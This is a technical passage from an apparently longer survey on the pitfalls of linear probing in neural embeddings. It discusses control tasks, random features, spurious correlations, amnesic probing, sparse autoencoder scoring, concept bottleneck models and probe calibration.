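A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the encoder. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these random tags. They call this a control task, and they define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

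| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe could memorise almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe was more selective, but it still got most of the random tags right.

Hewitt and Liang reason that only the probe itself can learn random tags, but a probe can look up a word's tag only if the embedding identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions their reasoning on similar grounds. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe, but its other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same tag in every sentence,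 so the best solution is pure memorisation.

The identifiability results are another reason for caution, because they show that selectivity depends on the embedding as well as on the probe. If the embedding contains three separate log-odds, clear pictures of the four configurations in the dog-and-cat collection form the corners of a tetrahedron, and a linear classifier can separate them under any labelling. An optimal encoder therefore allows perfect accuracy even when each configuration gets a random label. With the two-coordinate embedding for factorised posteriors, the four groups lie in a plane, and no line separates "dog, outdoors" and "cat, indoors" from the other two.

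More recent controls test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning succeeds. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another. For images, one could shuffle the "dog" labels separately among outdoor and indoor pictures, so that only the background still predicts them.

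### Random features

A concept can also be linearly readable without any training of the encoder. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove that enough random features allow a linear readout of any sufficiently smooth function of the input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error is at most ε once the number of features reaches

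d = k K² R² / (εδ)

where k is the number of functions to read out, K bounds the size of each feature, and R measures how complex the functions are for this kind of feature. For one function with K = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this is 1,000 features if R = 1 and 100,000 if R = 10. The function can be a concept's log-odds as well as its label, so even a probe with the correct probabilities does not prove that training put the concept there.

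Training makes a difference at ordinary sizes. Kutluozen and colleagues rendered scenes with people and animals and used linear regression to predict their positions from DINOv3's embeddings. R² was 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same network with random weights. Much of this gap came from the regression's penalty on large weights, which was the same for both networks but harmed the untrained one more because its features varied less. With a penalty tuned by cross-validation, the untrained network reached 0.66.

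They also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the embedding from the concepts, to measure how much of the embedding's variance the concepts explain. The positions explained 18% for DINOv3 and 2% for the untrained network. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, the share of variance explained was 28% of the maximum that the embeddings allowed for both CLIP and DINOv3, and 7% to 11% of it for untrained networks. Larger DINOv3 models predicted the positions better, but the positions explained less of their embeddings' variance.

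A small share of variance does not count against a probe that returns the posterior. With twenty independent concepts of equal strength, each explains only 5%. The uniqueness theorem does not fix the share either. If u and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, u accounts for half the variance of the embedding (u, v) but only 1/101 of that of (u, 10v), and a linear probe can read u exactly from both. (The share is the same in both models if an orthogonal map connects them, as for unit-length encoders with the same cosines.)

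The theorems explain why an encoder near the optimum should contain the log-odds of concepts that captions name. But an untrained encoder can pass the same test, so a successful probe doesn't show that a particular model contains these log-odds because it is near the optimum.

### Correlated concepts

A probe for dogs may rely on lawns if that improves its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on features other than the concept's own even when they don't improve its accuracy. When the concept's own features classify every training example correctly, the probe with the widest possible margin still gives weight to other features if these separate the examples closest to the boundary.

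For example, let the first coordinate be positive for dogs and negative for cats, and let the second be 1 outdoors and −1 indoors. The training set has dogs at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and cats at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone separates them with a margin of 1, but giving both coordinates equal weight widens the margin to 1.41. The resulting probe misclassifies a new indoor dog at (0.5, −1) as a cat.

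The proof by Kumar and colleagues is consistent with the earlier result that cross-entropy training finds the true log-odds, because the proof concerns separable classes and the earlier result concerns overlapping ones. But separable training sets are common. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested 28 layers on each of six text datasets, and a linear classifier fitted the training labels perfectly in 152 of the 168 cases.

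In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and varied how often pairs such as positive sentiment and science occurred together. The probes' log-odds tracked the true labels equally well until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.5, and then less well. Moderate correlation is therefore not always harmful, at least with this much data and with concepts that are plain in the text.

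### Presence and use

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a concept by removing the directions that probes find for it and checking whether accuracy on the network's main task falls. Kumar and colleagues applied the removal step to classifiers they had trained not to use the probed concept. On synthetic text, accuracy on the main task eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, because the removed directions also contained features that the task needed. Someone relying on amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers used the concept.

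Mueller and colleagues instead changed concepts inside two language models. For each concept, they found the sparse autoencoder feature that correlated best with it, raised that feature to five times its maximum, and used probes on the final layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. Across three kinds of autoencoder, the change in the target concept's log-odds averaged 0.25 to 0.84 times the total change in the other concepts. Raising a feature that detected one concept well therefore often changed several. The intervention was extreme, though, and they measured its effect with probes rather than from the models' own outputs.

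A probe's weights are not the right vector for changing a concept, even in a perfectly linear embedding. In the earlier example with f_1 = u + v and f_2 = 0.05v, the exact probe for u has weights (1, −20). Adding this vector to the embedding raises u by 401 and lowers v by 400, while adding (1, 0) raises u by 1 and leaves v unchanged.

CLIP is a simpler case because it uses an image embedding only to compute inner products with caption embeddings. So if the differences between caption embeddings span the space, any direction a probe can read affects some scores, though not always the expected ones, as with the swapped attributes. If another model takes CLIP's embeddings as input, we can't use theorems about the contrastive loss to determine which directions that model uses.

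### Scoring sparse autoencoders

Liu and colleagues use the log-posterior formula to justify comparing autoencoder features with probes, as they also did to test ConCA. They argue that if the embedding is linear in the log-posterior, a feature that stands for one concept should follow that concept's posterior. They score an autoencoder on each concept by the highest correlation between the probe's output and the exponential of any feature. They compared four variants on three Pythia models: top-k, batch-top-k, p-annealing and their own structured version, which combines sparse features with low-rank ones. The structured version did best, but the average score over the 27 concepts was below 0.8 for all four.

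The argument does not prove that individual features follow individual posteriors, because many sets of features can reconstruct the same embedding. As in the ConCA tests, the score measures only agreement with a probe, and the probe is trained on the same word pairs used to compute the score.

Choosing the best feature also inflates the score. Among 32,768 unrelated, normally distributed features, the best would reach a correlation of about 0.4 over 100 words, and above 0.9 over the eight words of the smallest concept. But a low score doesn't mean the autoencoder lost the concept. Mueller and colleagues found that concepts were usually spread over several features, and that a probe generally stopped improving after about ten features.

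### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model computes scores for named concepts, such as "yellow belly", and predicts a class, such as a bird species, from these scores alone. Post-hoc versions add this step to a frozen encoder, often CLIP. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) calls the concept scores faithful if they equal the mean of the concept given the image. For a yes-or-no concept, this mean is the posterior probability that the concept is present.

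Class-prediction accuracy is a poor test of faithfulness. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts with random directions and got accuracy similar to that of models with the same number of named concepts. With enough random directions, the final classifier can undo the projection and recover the original embedding.

They therefore also tested the concepts with Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes in 36 classes. After training, they replaced the final classifier with the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts. The first two rows of the table use true concept labels, from the task's own images or from visually different ones. The labels in the last three rows came from another model.

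| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

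None of the failures were visible with the trained classifier. Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts, but each image shows only a few of them, so "absent" is usually the correct answer.

Random label flips do no harm to a probe's predicted labels, but they pull its probabilities towards 0.5, as shown earlier. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that label errors are harmless if they are uncorrelated with the embedding, and they count random errors as uncorrelated. But a random flip lowers a label of 1 and raises a label of 0, so the error depends on the concept and correlates with any coordinate that encodes it.

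They also suggest ranking label sources by how strongly their errors correlate with the embedding. By this criterion, Grounding DINO is best, followed by CLIP and then DINOv3, the reverse of their order under the correct rule.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the final classifier, which could undo a meaningless projection, with a second concept layer on CLIP's text encoder. It then compares the concept scores of the image and the class name. But an object detector supplies the image labels, so its systematic errors can still make the concepts unfaithful. Accuracy was on average 3.94% below CLIP's after training on the target dataset, and 9.84% below in zero-shot classification.

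### Checking a probe's probabilities

Before treating a probe's outputs as probabilities, one should test its calibration on images not used to train it or choose its penalty. Among 100 images assigned a probability of about 0.9 of showing a dog, the standard error of the share that do is 0.03, so distinguishing 0.9 from 0.86 takes a few hundred images. Calibration should also hold within groups. If a probe assigns 0.7 to a set of images, but dogs appear in 90% of those with a bright background and 50% of those with a dark one, its probabilities don't account for the evidence in the background.

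These groups have to be defined by the image, not by the labels of another concept. For the earlier picture, which shows either a dog outdoors or a cat indoors, the correct p(dog|x) is 0.5. But 96% of such pictures labeled "outdoors" show dogs, so even the exact posterior would fail a calibration test on that group.

With labels for the place, one can also train separate dog probes on outdoor and indoor images. In the notation of the section on single concepts, the correct log-odds are a + J for the outdoor probe and a for the indoor probe. If the two probes have the same weights and offset, the posterior factorises. If only the offsets differ, J is constant, and the earlier error bound of |J|/2 applies. If the weights differ, either J varies between images or there are too few images to estimate the weights.

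A probe applied to a new collection needs the base-rate correction, and also a new calibration test if the images look different. When Kutluozen and colleagues applied their DINOv3 regressions to scenes drawn in another style, the average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. R² dropped as low as −58.8, and rescaling the outputs raised it only to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using how well a classifier can distinguish the two collections by their embeddings as a warning sign, which requires no concept labels. In comparisons among four collections, this measure correlated with the concept errors at above 0.9. But an exact probe would still work if p(c_k|x) had not changed, however different the embeddings were.

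Finally, one can compare the probe with single-concept captions by plotting its log-odds for dog versus cat against the score of "a dog" minus the score of "a cat". Under the conditions that make these captions an exact probe, the points should form a line with slope 1. If the slope is 0.5, either the probe's log-odds are too small or the score differences are too large, and the calibration test can show which.
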